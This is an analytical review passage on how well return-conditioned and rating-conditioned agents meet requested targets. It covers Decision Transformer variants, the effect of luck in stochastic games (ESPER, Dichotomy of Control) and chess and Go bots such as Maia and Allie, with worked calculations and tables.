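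Comparing Doctor's error with RADT's is less reliable than it looks, because the two seem to have been measured on different targets. Summed over six medium and medium-replay datasets, Doctor's error is 59.2 and RADT's is 63.8, which Pei and colleagues call comparable. However, all their figures for DT and RADT are identical to those published by Tanaka and colleagues, who used targets between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the data. Doctor's targets ran from zero to the best recorded return. The two ranges differ most on halfcheetah-medium, where Tanaka and colleagues' targets cover a very narrow band. This is also the only dataset where Doctor has the lower error (16.2 against 36.3). On the other five, RADT's errors sum to 27.5 and Doctor's to 43.0.

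### A maze with three targets

In one demonstration, Doctor steers a ball through a small maze for 300 steps. The reward at each step is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the ball's distance from the goal.

| Target | Achieved return | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.8 | 27.8 |
| 40 | 46.9 | 6.9 |
| 80 | 80.2 | 0.2 |

The achieved return rose with the target across all three results, and the two had a correlation of 0.97. The results are not calibrated, because at the lowest target the agent scored almost four times the points requested. Between targets of 10 and 40, the return rose by only 0.3 points for each extra point requested.

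The target of 10 may have been infeasible. Pei and colleagues note that even a ball that stays still collects rewards. To earn only 10 points in 300 steps, the ball would have to average 0.033 per step, which corresponds to a constant distance of 3.4 from the goal. The achieved return of 37.8 corresponds to a distance of about 2.1. If no point in the maze is far enough from the goal, no agent could have met the target.

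### Treatment targets in a simulated clinic

EpiCare, a simulator of medical treatment, is the most practical test of Doctor. The simulated patient has a hidden disease state, and the agent sees only symptoms before choosing a treatment. An episode ends with remission, an adverse event or a maximum number of treatments. Remission adds a fixed reward, an adverse event subtracts the same amount, and treatments and symptoms also reduce the return. The training data come from a program that imitates a cautious clinician.

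Pei and colleagues set the target at 0.4 or 0.8 times the best return in the data and ran 1,000 episodes. The table shows changes relative to an agent that simply imitates the data.

| Target, as a share of the best return | Clinical return | Adverse events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +22% | −52% |
| 0.8 | +65% | −40% |

Doubling the target raised Doctor's return by about 35% and its adverse events by about 25%, while the results for DT and MTM hardly changed. A clinician could therefore use Doctor's target to choose between a more aggressive and a more cautious treatment policy. But because the return did not double, Doctor can have met at most one of the two targets exactly.

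An average return also describes a single patient's outcome poorly. Remission carries a large reward and adverse events a large penalty, so a middling average probably reflects a mix of patients who recover and patients who do not. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that EpiCare is only a simulation and plan to test Doctor on real clinical data.

### How often intermediate targets collapse to modes

The sweep by Emmons and colleagues is direct evidence of collapse, but it covers one kind of agent on one dataset. For other agents, the published errors allow a rough count. On the seven targets used by Tanaka and colleagues, an agent that performs only at two fixed levels has a per-episode error of at least 14.3. Tanaka and colleagues tested four agents on medium-expert data for four robots, 16 combinations in all.

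Seven of the 16 errors are below 14.3, so two fixed levels can't explain them. These are the errors for RADT on all four robots and for DT, StARformer and DC on hopper. The other nine range from 14.6 to 24.9 and could have come from collapse to two levels, a flat curve or a constant offset. Hopper is probably the exception because its medium data contain a wide range of returns, which leaves no clean gap below the expert's level.

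In Yang and Zhang's study, two levels could also explain the errors of DT, DC and RADT on halfcheetah-medium-expert, but not the error of Q-ALIGN DT, whose average returns nearly matched the targets.

None of these studies reports a hit rate, so the share of episodes that meet an intermediate target is unknown. The published errors do set a lower limit in some cases. If the mean absolute error over all episodes is $E$, the share of episodes that miss by more than $\varepsilon$ can't exceed $E/\varepsilon$, which gives

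$$\text{hit rate} \ge 1 - \frac{E}{\varepsilon}$$

If Tanaka and colleagues computed their errors per episode, RADT's hit rate across all seven targets, with a tolerance of 10 points, is at least 82% on halfcheetah-medium-replay and 52% on hopper-medium-expert. DT's is at least 28% on halfcheetah-medium-replay. If every miss fell on the five targets between the lowest and the highest, RADT's hit rate on those five could be as low as 75% and 33%, respectively.

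On the medium-expert data for halfcheetah and walker2d, all four agents' errors exceed 10, so the formula gives no lower limit on their hit rates. Q-ALIGN DT's error of 1.2 on halfcheetah-medium-expert is the error of its averages over 30 episodes, and single episodes can miss the target by much more. Their root mean squared error could be as large as about $1.24 \times \sqrt{30}$, or 6.8 points. At most $(6.8/10)^2$, or about 46%, of the episodes can then miss by more than 10 points, so the hit rate over the whole grid is at least roughly 54%. But more than 40% of the targets on that grid lie in the gap between the two recorded levels, and all the misses could be there.

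## Environments with chance, and the spread at each target

The misses described so far came from gaps in the data or from agents that had learned too little from the data. Luck causes another kind of miss, which more data can't fix. A return label records the reward an episode earned, part of which may have been due to luck. An agent trained on such labels copies the actions of lucky episodes but, as Russo points out, can't re-create the luck.

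### A bet that looks like a good example

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a one-move game. The game has three actions, and the recorded player chose each a third of the time. Action $a_2$ always gives a reward of 1. Action $a_1$ is a bet that gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. Action $a_0$ is a worse bet, with an average of −5.

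Suppose the user asks for 1. Bayes' rule gives the share of $a_1$ among the recorded episodes that earned exactly 1:

$$P(a_1 \mid 1) = \frac{\frac13\times\frac12}{\frac13\times 0+\frac13\times\frac12+\frac13\times 1} = \frac13$$

The other two thirds of these episodes took $a_2$. An ideal agent with unlimited data therefore bets in a third of its episodes, and its average return is 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1, or −0.17. The lost bets would have revealed the danger, but they carry the label −6, so they have no influence on a request for 1. Other requests go wrong too:

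| Requested return | What the ideal agent does | Average achieved return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes $a_1$ a third of the time, otherwise $a_2$ | −0.17 |
| −6 | always takes $a_1$ | −2.5 |
| the amount $a_0$ pays when it wins | always takes $a_0$ | −5 |

At a target of 1, the agent still has a hit rate of 83%, because it bets in only a third of its episodes and wins half of those bets. The recorded player earned a return of 1 in half of all episodes, so this agrees with Russo's guarantee that the ideal agent hits a target at least as often as the recorded player did. The average is bad because the few misses are large.

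*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action yields a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, while another always yields 10. An agent that has learned perfectly gets 10 when asked for 10, but when asked for 100 it takes the risky action and averages 1. Its response curve falls as the target rises, so a falling curve in a noisy environment is not necessarily a training fault.

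Yang and Zhang's order penalty might catch this error, because their critic estimates average returns. Raising the target from 10 to 100 would lower the estimated value from 10 to 1, and the program would add a penalty of 9. But their robot simulators involve very little chance, so their results don't show whether the penalty works when returns depend heavily on luck.

### Labels that leave out the luck

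Paster and colleagues propose ESPER, a method that labels each episode with the average return of a group of similar episodes. In the gambling game, grouping episodes by action is enough. Every $a_1$ episode gets the label −2.5, whether the agent won or lost, and every $a_2$ episode gets the label 1. An agent asked for a return of 1 then chooses only $a_2$.

In longer games, the program has to find suitable groups:

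1. One network assigns each recorded episode to a group. Another tries to predict the next state from the history and the group. The first network learns to make the group informative about the player's actions but useless for predicting the next state.
2. A further network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The program trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy, with these averages in place of the returns.

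The grouping network minimises

$$L = -\beta_{\text{act}}\log p(a_t \mid s_t, I) + \beta_{\text{adv}}\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t,I)$$

where $I$ is the group and the two constants set the balance. The first term is small when the group helps to predict the action. The second is small when the group gives no help in predicting the next state, which is where the luck would show.

Paster and colleagues prove that an ideal agent that remembers the history can reproduce a label in every episode exactly when the label doesn't help predict the next state once the history is known. An earlier draft claimed this for agents that see only the present state, but Yang and colleagues refuted it with a counterexample. A player chooses 0 or 1 twice, and the sequences 00 and 11 share one label, while 01 and 10 share another. An agent without memory that is asked for the first label learns to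 pick each number half the time at both steps, so half its episodes get the second label.

Even then, the agent is certain only to match the group's average return over many episodes. Its returns in single episodes may still vary widely.

### Requested and achieved returns in three games of chance

Besides the gambling game, Paster and colleagues tested two longer games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it has a 20% chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column when it should. Half the data come from a nearly optimal player and half from one who stacks every piece on the right, relying on the opponent to make that mistake. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In 2048, the player merges numbered tiles while new ones appear at random, and earns 1 for building a 128 tile.

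The table gives each agent's best average return, where 1 is the maximum. CQL is an established offline method that estimates values and takes no target.

| Game | DT | Simple network with a target | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

DT's gambling result is close to the theoretical −0.17, given a standard deviation of 0.24 between training seeds. For Connect Four, a rough calculation also gives a value near DT's result of 0.80. If the stacking player wins a fifth of its games and the other player wins all of them, one recorded win in six comes from the stacking player. An agent that copied the stacking player in one game out of six, and the other player in the rest, would win 87% of its games and average 0.73. The paper says that a return-conditioned agent achieves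 at most 0.2 here, which fits the simple network but not DT.

ESPER's response curves followed the target much better. Its average return ranged from −5 to 1 in the gambling game, and it could win or lose on request in Connect Four. In 2048, changing the target moved its win rate between about 30% and 80%, whereas the return-conditioned agent won at most about 60% of games. Training the return-conditioned agent on all 5 million recorded frames instead of 5% of them did not improve its results, as the theory predicts.

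These results come from plots, with no calibration error reported, and the close match holds only for targets within the range of averages that ESPER found. ESPER also needs a decent model of how states follow one another, and its results can vary with the grouping found in training.

### A consistency guarantee

Yang and colleagues' method, Dichotomy of Control, describes each recorded episode by a list of numbers, $z$, in place of its return. During training, $z$ must satisfy

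$$\text{MI}(r_t; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = \text{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

Here MI is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other. The description may therefore contain the player's actions but not the player's luck. A separate network estimates $V(z)$, the average return of recorded episodes with description $z$.

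They call the agent consistent if its true average return when given $z$ equals $V(z)$. They prove consistency assuming that the data reflect the environment's real probabilities, the networks learn perfectly and the constraint holds exactly. In practice, training only penalises violations of the constraint.

The proof shows, though the theorem doesn't state, that the episodes of an agent with memory follow the same probabilities as the recorded episodes with description $z$, so both sets of returns have the same spread. A developer could therefore estimate the spread from the data before running the agent. For an agent without memory, Yang and colleagues prove only that the average returns match.

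The experiments used the method to get high returns. The program draws many values of $z$ and gives the agent the one with the highest $V(z)$. A user who wanted a return of 50 could presumably choose a $z$ whose $V(z)$ is near 50, but the experiments did not test this.

In one experiment with two arms, the better arm gave a reward of 1 with probability $1-p$ and the other with probability $p$, but the player in the recorded data pulled the better arm only a fraction $p$ of the time. Each arm therefore produced half of the successes, so an agent asked for 1 chooses each arm half the time. With $p = 0.1$, it averages 0.5, while always choosing the better arm would average 0.9. Return-conditioned learning favored neither arm at every $p$ tested, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average.

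It also generally beat DT on robot tasks with added noise. DT had one target per task, so none of these experiments produced a response curve.

### Practice can preserve the error

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows that agents may fail to discover which successes were lucky, even if they gather new episodes as they learn. In its example, an episode is one move, and the user asks the agent to finish in state 0 or state 1, each half the time. Action 0 leads to state 0 with probability $\alpha$, and action 1 leads to state 1 with the same probability. The best agent always takes the matching action and succeeds with probability $\alpha$.

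After each round, the program relabels every episode with the state it actually reached and retrains the agent. Both actions are equally common overall, so among the episodes that ended in state 1, a fraction $\alpha$ took action 1. The retrained agent copies this fraction, and its chance of success is

$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, this is 0.52 instead of the possible 0.60. The next round produces the same fractions, so the agent never improves. An agent that starts perfect falls from 0.60 to 0.52 after one round, because relabelling discards the request each action was meant to fulfil.

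The loss is $(1-\alpha)(2\alpha-1)$, which shrinks to zero as the game becomes deterministic. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. If an environment is close enough to deterministic, the agent's success rate is close to the best possible after any fixed number of rounds of practice. The paper proves the same for unlimited practice under further conditions, or for a variant that mixes some random choice into the policy.

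In one non-deterministic environment, the success rate jumps when the probabilities change only slightly. The results assume finitely many states, unlimited data and perfect learning, so they don't show how much noise a real robot or game could tolerate.

### Where the spread comes from

Repeated runs at one target can differ for four reasons: the environment is random, the agent samples its actions from probabilities, episodes start in different states, and training with another seed produces another agent. If $X$ is the return at a given target, $\theta$ the training seed and $s_1$ the starting state, then

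$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid\theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}_{s_1}(\mathbb{E}[X\mid\theta,s_1])\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(X\mid\theta,s_1)\big]$$

The first term is the variation between trained copies, the second is the variation from starting states, and the third is the variation from sampled actions and the environment together. A user with one trained copy experiences only the variation within that copy.

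In the gambling game with a target of 1, the ideal agent's returns have a variance of 6.8, of which 2.7 comes from the random choice between $a_1$ and $a_2$ and 4.1 from the outcome of the bet. An agent that always took its most probable action would choose $a_2$ and remove both sources of variance. This approach fails in the game with the long shot because every episode that earned 100 took the risky action.

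A variance of 6.8 means a standard deviation of 2.6 between episodes. The published figure for DT is 0.24, about a tenth as large, because it measures variation between seeds. Paster and colleagues list 100 evaluation episodes in their settings. If each seed's score is an average over 100 episodes, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 2.6/√100, or 0.26. The published variation may therefore be entirely evaluation noise.

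### Targets that only an average can meet

An episode of 2048 has a return of 0 or 1, so any agent asked for 0.5 will miss by 0.5 every time. A hit rate of zero at that target would therefore not be evidence against the agent. A fairer test would compare the agent's error per episode with the smallest error any policy could achieve in that environment.

How a faithful agent should act depends on whether the target applies to each episode or only to the average. In the gambling game, suppose the user asks for a return of −0.75. An agent that takes $a_1$ and $a_2$ equally often achieves this average, but it earns 1 in three-quarters of episodes and −6 in the rest, so it misses the target by 2.6 points on average. An agent that always takes $a_2$ earns 1 in every episode, so its average is wrong, but it misses by only 1.75 points each time.

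In Connect Four, an agent could meet a target of 0 by drawing every game or by winning half and losing half. Labelling games with their average return can't distinguish the two. Yang and colleagues raise a related objection to ESPER, that two different behaviours with the same average share a label, so the agent may learn a blend of both.

EpiCare, the simulated clinic that Pei and colleagues used in 2025, is the nearest recent counterpart to these games. Doctor's training labels are the returns of single recorded episodes, which include the effects of luck, but its value check compares the target with an estimated expected return. This should filter out some actions that did well only by luck, although estimates that lean towards the better outcomes may still rate such actions too highly.

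### Asking for a whole distribution

Furuta, Matsuo and Gu (2021), in *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching*, let the user ask for a distribution instead of a total. Their Categorical Decision Transformer receives a histogram of the rewards or state features still to come, such as how often the robot should move at each speed. They score the result with the Wasserstein distance. For two equally large sets of numbers, the program sorts both and averages the distances between partners:

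$$W = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lvert x_{(j)} - y_{(j)}\rvert$$

Over ten steps, an episode that earns 5 points at every step and one that alternates between 0 and 10 points both have a return of 50. The Wasserstein distance between their rewards is 5, so the score reflects a difference in behaviour that doesn't show in the return. Furuta and colleagues report that their agent could match distributions absent from its training data, sometimes including an artificial one with two peaks.

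Their histograms describe steps within an episode, but a tester could apply the same distance to the returns across episodes at one target. If the user wants 50 every time, the distance equals the average of each episode's absolute error. If the user wants half the games to score 0 and half to score 100, the Gambling agent from the invented examples would have a distance of zero at a target of 50.

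Histograms don't solve the problem of luck. Furuta and colleagues argue that every recorded episode is an optimal example of how to achieve its own statistics, but Paster and colleagues reply that this fails in games of chance. An $a_1$ episode that won counts as an optimal example of how to earn 1 point, but an agent that copies it loses 2.5 points on average.

### What the published variation covers

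The studies of target-following measure variation in different ways:

| Study | Variation reported |
|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | standard deviation between 100 episodes of one trained agent |
| Kumar and colleagues | single episodes, in a heat map |
| Ashley and colleagues | standard deviation for 30 training runs together |
| Paster and colleagues | standard deviation between training seeds |
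| Yang and colleagues | averages over five seeds |
| Tanaka and colleagues | standard error across three seeds |
| Yang and Zhang | standard error across five seeds |

Only the two 2019 studies, by Srivastava and Kumar and their colleagues, clearly show variation between episodes.

Returns can vary even on the MuJoCo robots, whose simulators Yang and colleagues describe as deterministic by default. If the agent also outputs a single action instead of sampling one, all variation between episodes of the same trained copy must come from the starting state. Small differences at the start can grow, for example if one makes a hopper fall.

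On halfcheetah-medium-expert, Paster and colleagues used a target of 6,000, which is 51 on the D4RL scale and lies in the gap between the medium agent's average of 41 and the expert's 88. DT averaged 42.9, 8 points below the target, with a standard deviation of only 0.35 between seeds, so it appears to have fallen back to the medium agent's level. ESPER averaged 67.0, 16 points above the target, with a standard deviation of 11.1.

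At least one copy of ESPER must have averaged a return between the two recorded levels. If each copy had stuck to one level or the other, the standard deviation between copies would have been at least 23. The copy in between may have run at an intermediate speed in every episode, or it may have run like the medium agent in some episodes and like the expert in others. A histogram of its returns from 100 episodes would show which.

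## Games in which the agent is asked for a skill level

In chess and Go, a user can ask an agent for a rating instead of a return. A rating summarises a player's results over many games, so one lucky win barely changes it, whereas luck in a single episode fully affects that episode's return label. People of nearly every level play these games online, so the training data have few of the gaps that cause problems in the robot datasets. The achieved rating is harder to measure, because each game ends only in a win, a draw or a loss, and a tester has to estimate the rating from many games against opponents with known ratings.

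### From scores to ratings

The Elo system predicts a player's average score per game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If the player's rating is $d$ points above the opponent's, the expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

For a gap of 49 points, $10^{-49/400}$ is 0.754, so the expected score is 1/1.754, or 57%. A gap of 200 points gives 76%. To get from an average score $p$ to a rating difference, the tester runs the formula backwards:

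$$d = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The conversion is very sensitive near 0% and 100%. A score of 98% corresponds to a difference of 676 points and a score of 99.9% to 1,200, so one or two lost games in a hundred can change the result by 500 points. The measurement is much more precise when the opponents are close to the agent's level.

### The Maia bots

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues trained nine chess networks called Maia on games from Lichess, a free chess site. Each network learned from 12 million games between players rated in the same 100-point band, and the bands run from the 1100s to the 1900s. The user requests a level by picking a network, which plays the move it predicts a human in its band would most likely make, without looking ahead.

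The paper measures how well the networks predict human moves, not how well they play, but some of them also play on Lichess as bots and have ratings there. In late May 2024, the bot trained on games between players rated in the 1100s was rated 1,432 in blitz (3 to 8 minutes per player), 1,513 in rapid (8 to 15 minutes) and 1,582 in classical (longer games). In April 2026, the bot trained on the 1900s was rated 1,686 in blitz. In blitz, both bots were more than 200 points outside their bands, the lower one above and the upper one below. An 800-point difference in the request produced a difference of only about 250 points in blitz, much like the Sluggish agent from the invented examples, although the two ratings are nearly two years apart.

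Lichess rates each speed separately. A network that doesn't look ahead should gain nothing from more time, so the lower bot's 150-point range probably comes from its opponents and from differences between the rating pools. Ratings also drift over time, and the same bot's classical rating fell from 1,605 on 20 May 2024 to 1,576 three days later.

### Why an imitator can outplay the people it copies

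Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues wrote in a post, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, that every Maia network plays above the rating band it was trained on. They compared the lowest network to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes average out.

For example, suppose 40% of players find the good move in some position, and the rest split evenly among five different mistakes, at 12% each. A network that always plays the most common move finds the good one every time, so it outplays the people it learned from. If 60% of players made the same mistake, the network would always make it too. The effect therefore depends on how much people's mistakes differ.

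A program can avoid the effect by drawing moves at random with the predicted probabilities $p_i$. More generally, it can draw move $i$ with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. At $T=1$, the program finds the good move 40% of the time, as the players do. At $T=0.5$ it finds it 69% of the time, and as $T$ approaches zero it always plays the most common move.

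The upper bot's blitz rating contradicts the developers' general claim. Averaging removes individual slips, but strong players also calculate several moves ahead, which a network without search can't do directly. This may be why imitation produces bots that are too strong at the bottom of the scale and too weak at the top.

### Predicting moves at a level, and playing at that level

Each Maia network predicted between 46% and 53% of human moves in the rating band it was trained for, and was most accurate near that band. But the networks for the 1100s and the 1900s chose the same move in 65% of positions. Two players can agree on most moves and still differ greatly in strength, because a few bad moves can lose a game.

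An agent of the wrong strength can even score higher on move accuracy than one of the right strength. In the invented position, a network that always plays the good move matches 40% of the players. A network that draws moves with the correct probabilities plays exactly as well as the players do, but matches only 0.4² + 5 × 0.12², or 23%, of them. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) similarly object that move accuracy penalises natural human variation.

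*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced Maia's nine networks with one that takes both players' skill levels as input. It predicted 53.3% of moves on average, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network. The probability of the correct move rose at every step up in skill in 27% of positions for Maia-2 and in about 1% for the original networks. This is monotonicity for single moves rather than for results. Maia-2 also puts all players above 2000 in one group, so requests for 2100 and 2500 give it the same input. In the online experiment, people asked Maia-2 for a rematch slightly more often than Maia (41.2% against 40.3%), which measures its appeal rather than its strength.

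Work from 2026 has continued to improve move prediction. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3, which takes exact ratings as input, predicts 57.1% of moves, but its tests of playing strength used a different network, trained to win. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) also uses a single imitation network, for ratings from 400 to 2,800. Better prediction doesn't establish that Maia-3 or this imitation network plays at the rating a user requests.

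### Allie against 2,412 people

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, measured playing strength directly. Their model, Allie, learned from 91 million Lichess blitz games, with roughly equal numbers from each 100-point band. It has one learned vector for a rating of 500 and another for 3,000, and represents a rating $k$ as a mixture:

$$e_k = \gamma\,e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\,e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

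The input for a requested rating of 1,500 is a mix of 60% weak and 40% strong. Neighbouring ratings have similar inputs, so the model can learn about 1,500 from games at 1,450 and 1,550.

Four versions of Allie played people on Lichess:

- The basic version requests its opponent's rating and draws moves at temperature 1, without looking ahead.
- The search version also explores 50 continuations before each move.
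- The adaptive version explores 50 on average, but more in positions where Allie predicts that a human would think longer.
- The greedy version always requests 2,500 and plays the most likely move.

The original Maia networks also played, and each opponent faced the network closest to their rating. Zhang and colleagues sorted the opponents into 200-point groups and calculated each system's rating against every group. The skill gap is the absolute difference between this rating and the group's average rating.

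| System | Average gap | Largest gap | Rating against 1100s | Rating against 2500s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1,251 | 2,138 |
| Allie, basic | 127 | 351 | 1,134 | 2,136 |
| Allie, search | 80 | 166 | 1,180 | 2,318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1,196 | 2,528 |
| Allie, greedy | 328 | 677 | 1,799 | 2,260 |

The average gap with adaptive search would give the stronger side a score of about 57%, compared with 67% without search. Nearly all the improvement comes from games against strong players, where adaptive search adds 392 points. Against the weakest group, it makes Allie slightly too strong.

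Move accuracy hardly reflects any of this. Both search versions matched 55.9% of human moves, and the basic version matched 55.7%. The basic version was four percentage points more accurate than Maia, yet the two were equally weak against the 2500s.

Search can make play more or less human-like. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that search reduced Maia's accuracy in predicting human moves by 5 to 10 points, but *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) later reported search settings that raised both accuracy and win rate.

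The greedy version shows how much a measured rating depends on the opponents. The requested skill level never changed, but the version's rating was 461 points higher against the strongest group than against the weakest. This may be partly because small changes in an extreme score change the calculated rating a lot. Against a 1,100-rated player, a rating of 1,799 corresponds to a score of 98.2%, and 2,260 to 99.9%, so a couple of blunders per hundred games could explain the difference.

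Inconsistent play has the same effect. Suppose an agent asked for a rating of 1,500 plays like a 2,000 in half its games and like a 1,000 in the other half. It scores 50% against 1,500-rated opponents, so its measured rating is 1,500 and its skill gap is zero. As with the Gambling agent, the average score doesn't reveal the inconsistency. Against opponents rated 1,000 and 2,000, its measured ratings would be about 1,190 and 1,810.

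In the other Allie versions, the requested skill level and the opponent changed together, so the table doesn't isolate how playing strength responds to the request. But the adaptive version scored about half against both beginners and grandmaster-level opponents. No consistent player of fixed strength could do that, so it must have adjusted its strength.

### Strength-adjusted search in Go and chess

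Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, changed the search itself. They trained a network to give each move a strength score $\beta$, which is higher for moves typical of stronger players. The training uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

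This is the Elo formula on another scale. When the program searches, it gives lower priority to moves whose scores are far from the average for the requested rank. Doctor, described earlier, similarly picks the action whose estimated value is closest to the return-to-go.

In chess, the program played at every setting against itself at the 1600–1799 setting. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the Elo formula to the win rates, treated as average scores.

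| Requested band | Requested difference | Win rate | Achieved difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2400–2599 | +800 | 84.8% | +299 |
| 2200–2399 | +600 | 76.2% | +202 |
| 2000–2199 | +400 | 74.2% | +184 |
| 1800–1999 | +200 | 63.6% | +97 |
| 1600–1799 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 1400–1599 | −200 | 38.4% | −82 |
| 1200–1399 | −400 | 24.4% | −196 |
| 1000–1199 | −600 | 17.2% | −273 |

The achieved rating rose with each increase in the requested rating, but by only about 570 points over a requested range of 1,400. The experiment also can't show whether the middle setting plays at 1,700, because none of the opponents were human.

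In Go, the eleven requested ranks ran from 9 dan, the strongest, to 3–5 kyu. Several pairs of adjacent ranks had almost the same win rate against the 5-dan setting: 73.6% and 73.2% for 9 and 8 dan, 43.6% and 43.2% for 4 and 3 dan, and 22.4% and 20.8% for 2 and 1 dan. Overall, the win rates seem to fall into about six levels. The margin of error is roughly six points either way, which implies about 250 games per setting. Chance could therefore have produced some of these near-ties, but the data don't support a claim of eleven distinct levels.

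A program can predict human moves well and still play poorly. In Go, an earlier version of the program matched 52.9% of human moves, more than any other program in the comparison, but won at most 6% of its games at any setting. Its strength network was trained without random moves, so it misjudged moves that people rarely play.

Chen, Shih and Wu also trained the strength network on only the highest and lowest Go ranks, then tested how accurately it identified players' ranks across all eleven. It passed 80% accuracy after 38 games, compared with 15 for a network trained on every rank. The network can therefore recognise levels missing from its training data, but this experiment didn't test whether the program can play at them.

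### Strength settings calibrated by hand

Developers have long offered weaker opponents by handicapping a strong engine and measuring the result. The most common method is to limit how far the engine looks ahead, but strength doesn't fall in proportion. *On Strength Adjustment for MCTS-Based Programs* (2019) describes a catastrophic drop in strength once the amount of search falls below a threshold. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that the depth-limited versions of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, that they tested all matched strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, so a weakened engine did not play like a weak human.

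Another method keeps the search and adds randomness to the final choice. If the search explored move $i$ $N_i$ times, the program plays it with probability

$$\frac{N_i^{\,z}}{\sum_j N_j^{\,z}}$$

where $z$ is the strength setting. With two moves explored 80 and 20 times, the program plays the first 94% of the time at $z=2$, 80% at $z=1$ and 50% at $z=0$. The value of $z$ corresponds to no particular rank, so Chen, Shih and Wu tuned it until the win rates were comparable to those of their own program. The tuned program covered a similar range in Go, from 75.6% down to 8.0%, but matched only 42.6% of human moves, against 51.3% for theirs. Its win rates also hardly changed between 7 dan and 4 dan.

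Hand calibration has one clear advantage because someone measured each setting's strength before giving it a number. The same procedure would improve a rating-conditioned agent whose response curve rises steadily. According to the chess table, a user who wants an opponent 200 points above the middle setting would need to request the band 600 points above it. No correction could supply an opponent 800 points above the middle setting, because the highest setting reaches only 299 points above it.

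Even a calibrated rating is valid only within the pool of players used to calibrate it. *CHSM8* (2026) tests a chess model against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2,000 and cautions that this figure comes from an engine calibration and is not a rating from Lichess or from FIDE, the international chess federation.

### How much a rating test can resolve

Rating tests have strengths that sweeps over target returns lack. Human opponents are independent of the agent's designers and respond to its weaknesses. They also vary widely in skill, so the tester can check the middle of the scale as easily as the ends. The tests also measure skill on the scale the user had in mind.

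*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a benchmark for learning the video game StarCraft II from recorded human games, reports a 90% win rate over an earlier imitation agent, which corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points. A result against one opponent measures how strong an agent is, but not whether it can play at a requested intermediate level.

The main weakness is the small number of games behind each rating. Allie's 7,483 games covered five systems and eight groups of opponents, or about 190 per combination if spread evenly. The standard error of each measured rating would then be about 25 points, so even a perfectly matched agent would show an average gap of about 20. Some of the adaptive version's 49-point gap may be noise, but noise can't explain the difference between 49 and 127. Detecting a true gap of 49 points with 80% probability takes about 400 games. *Mixture of Masters* (2026)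 reports an uncertainty with each rating, based on 600 games against six levels of Stockfish, but those ratings measure the models' strength, not their response to a requested rating.

A win or a loss also can't show how far a single game was from the requested level, so these tests give no hit rate. Estimating strength from the moves might eventually provide that measurement. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) identified Go players' levels with 80% accuracy from 10 games and 92% from 20. The method needs too many games to judge a single one, and an estimator trained on human play may misjudge an agent's less human moves.

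The Allie study used independent opponents but changed them along with the requested rating. Chen, Shih and Wu kept the opponent fixed, but it was their own program. A cleaner experiment would vary the requested rating while the agent plays the same mixed group of people at every setting.
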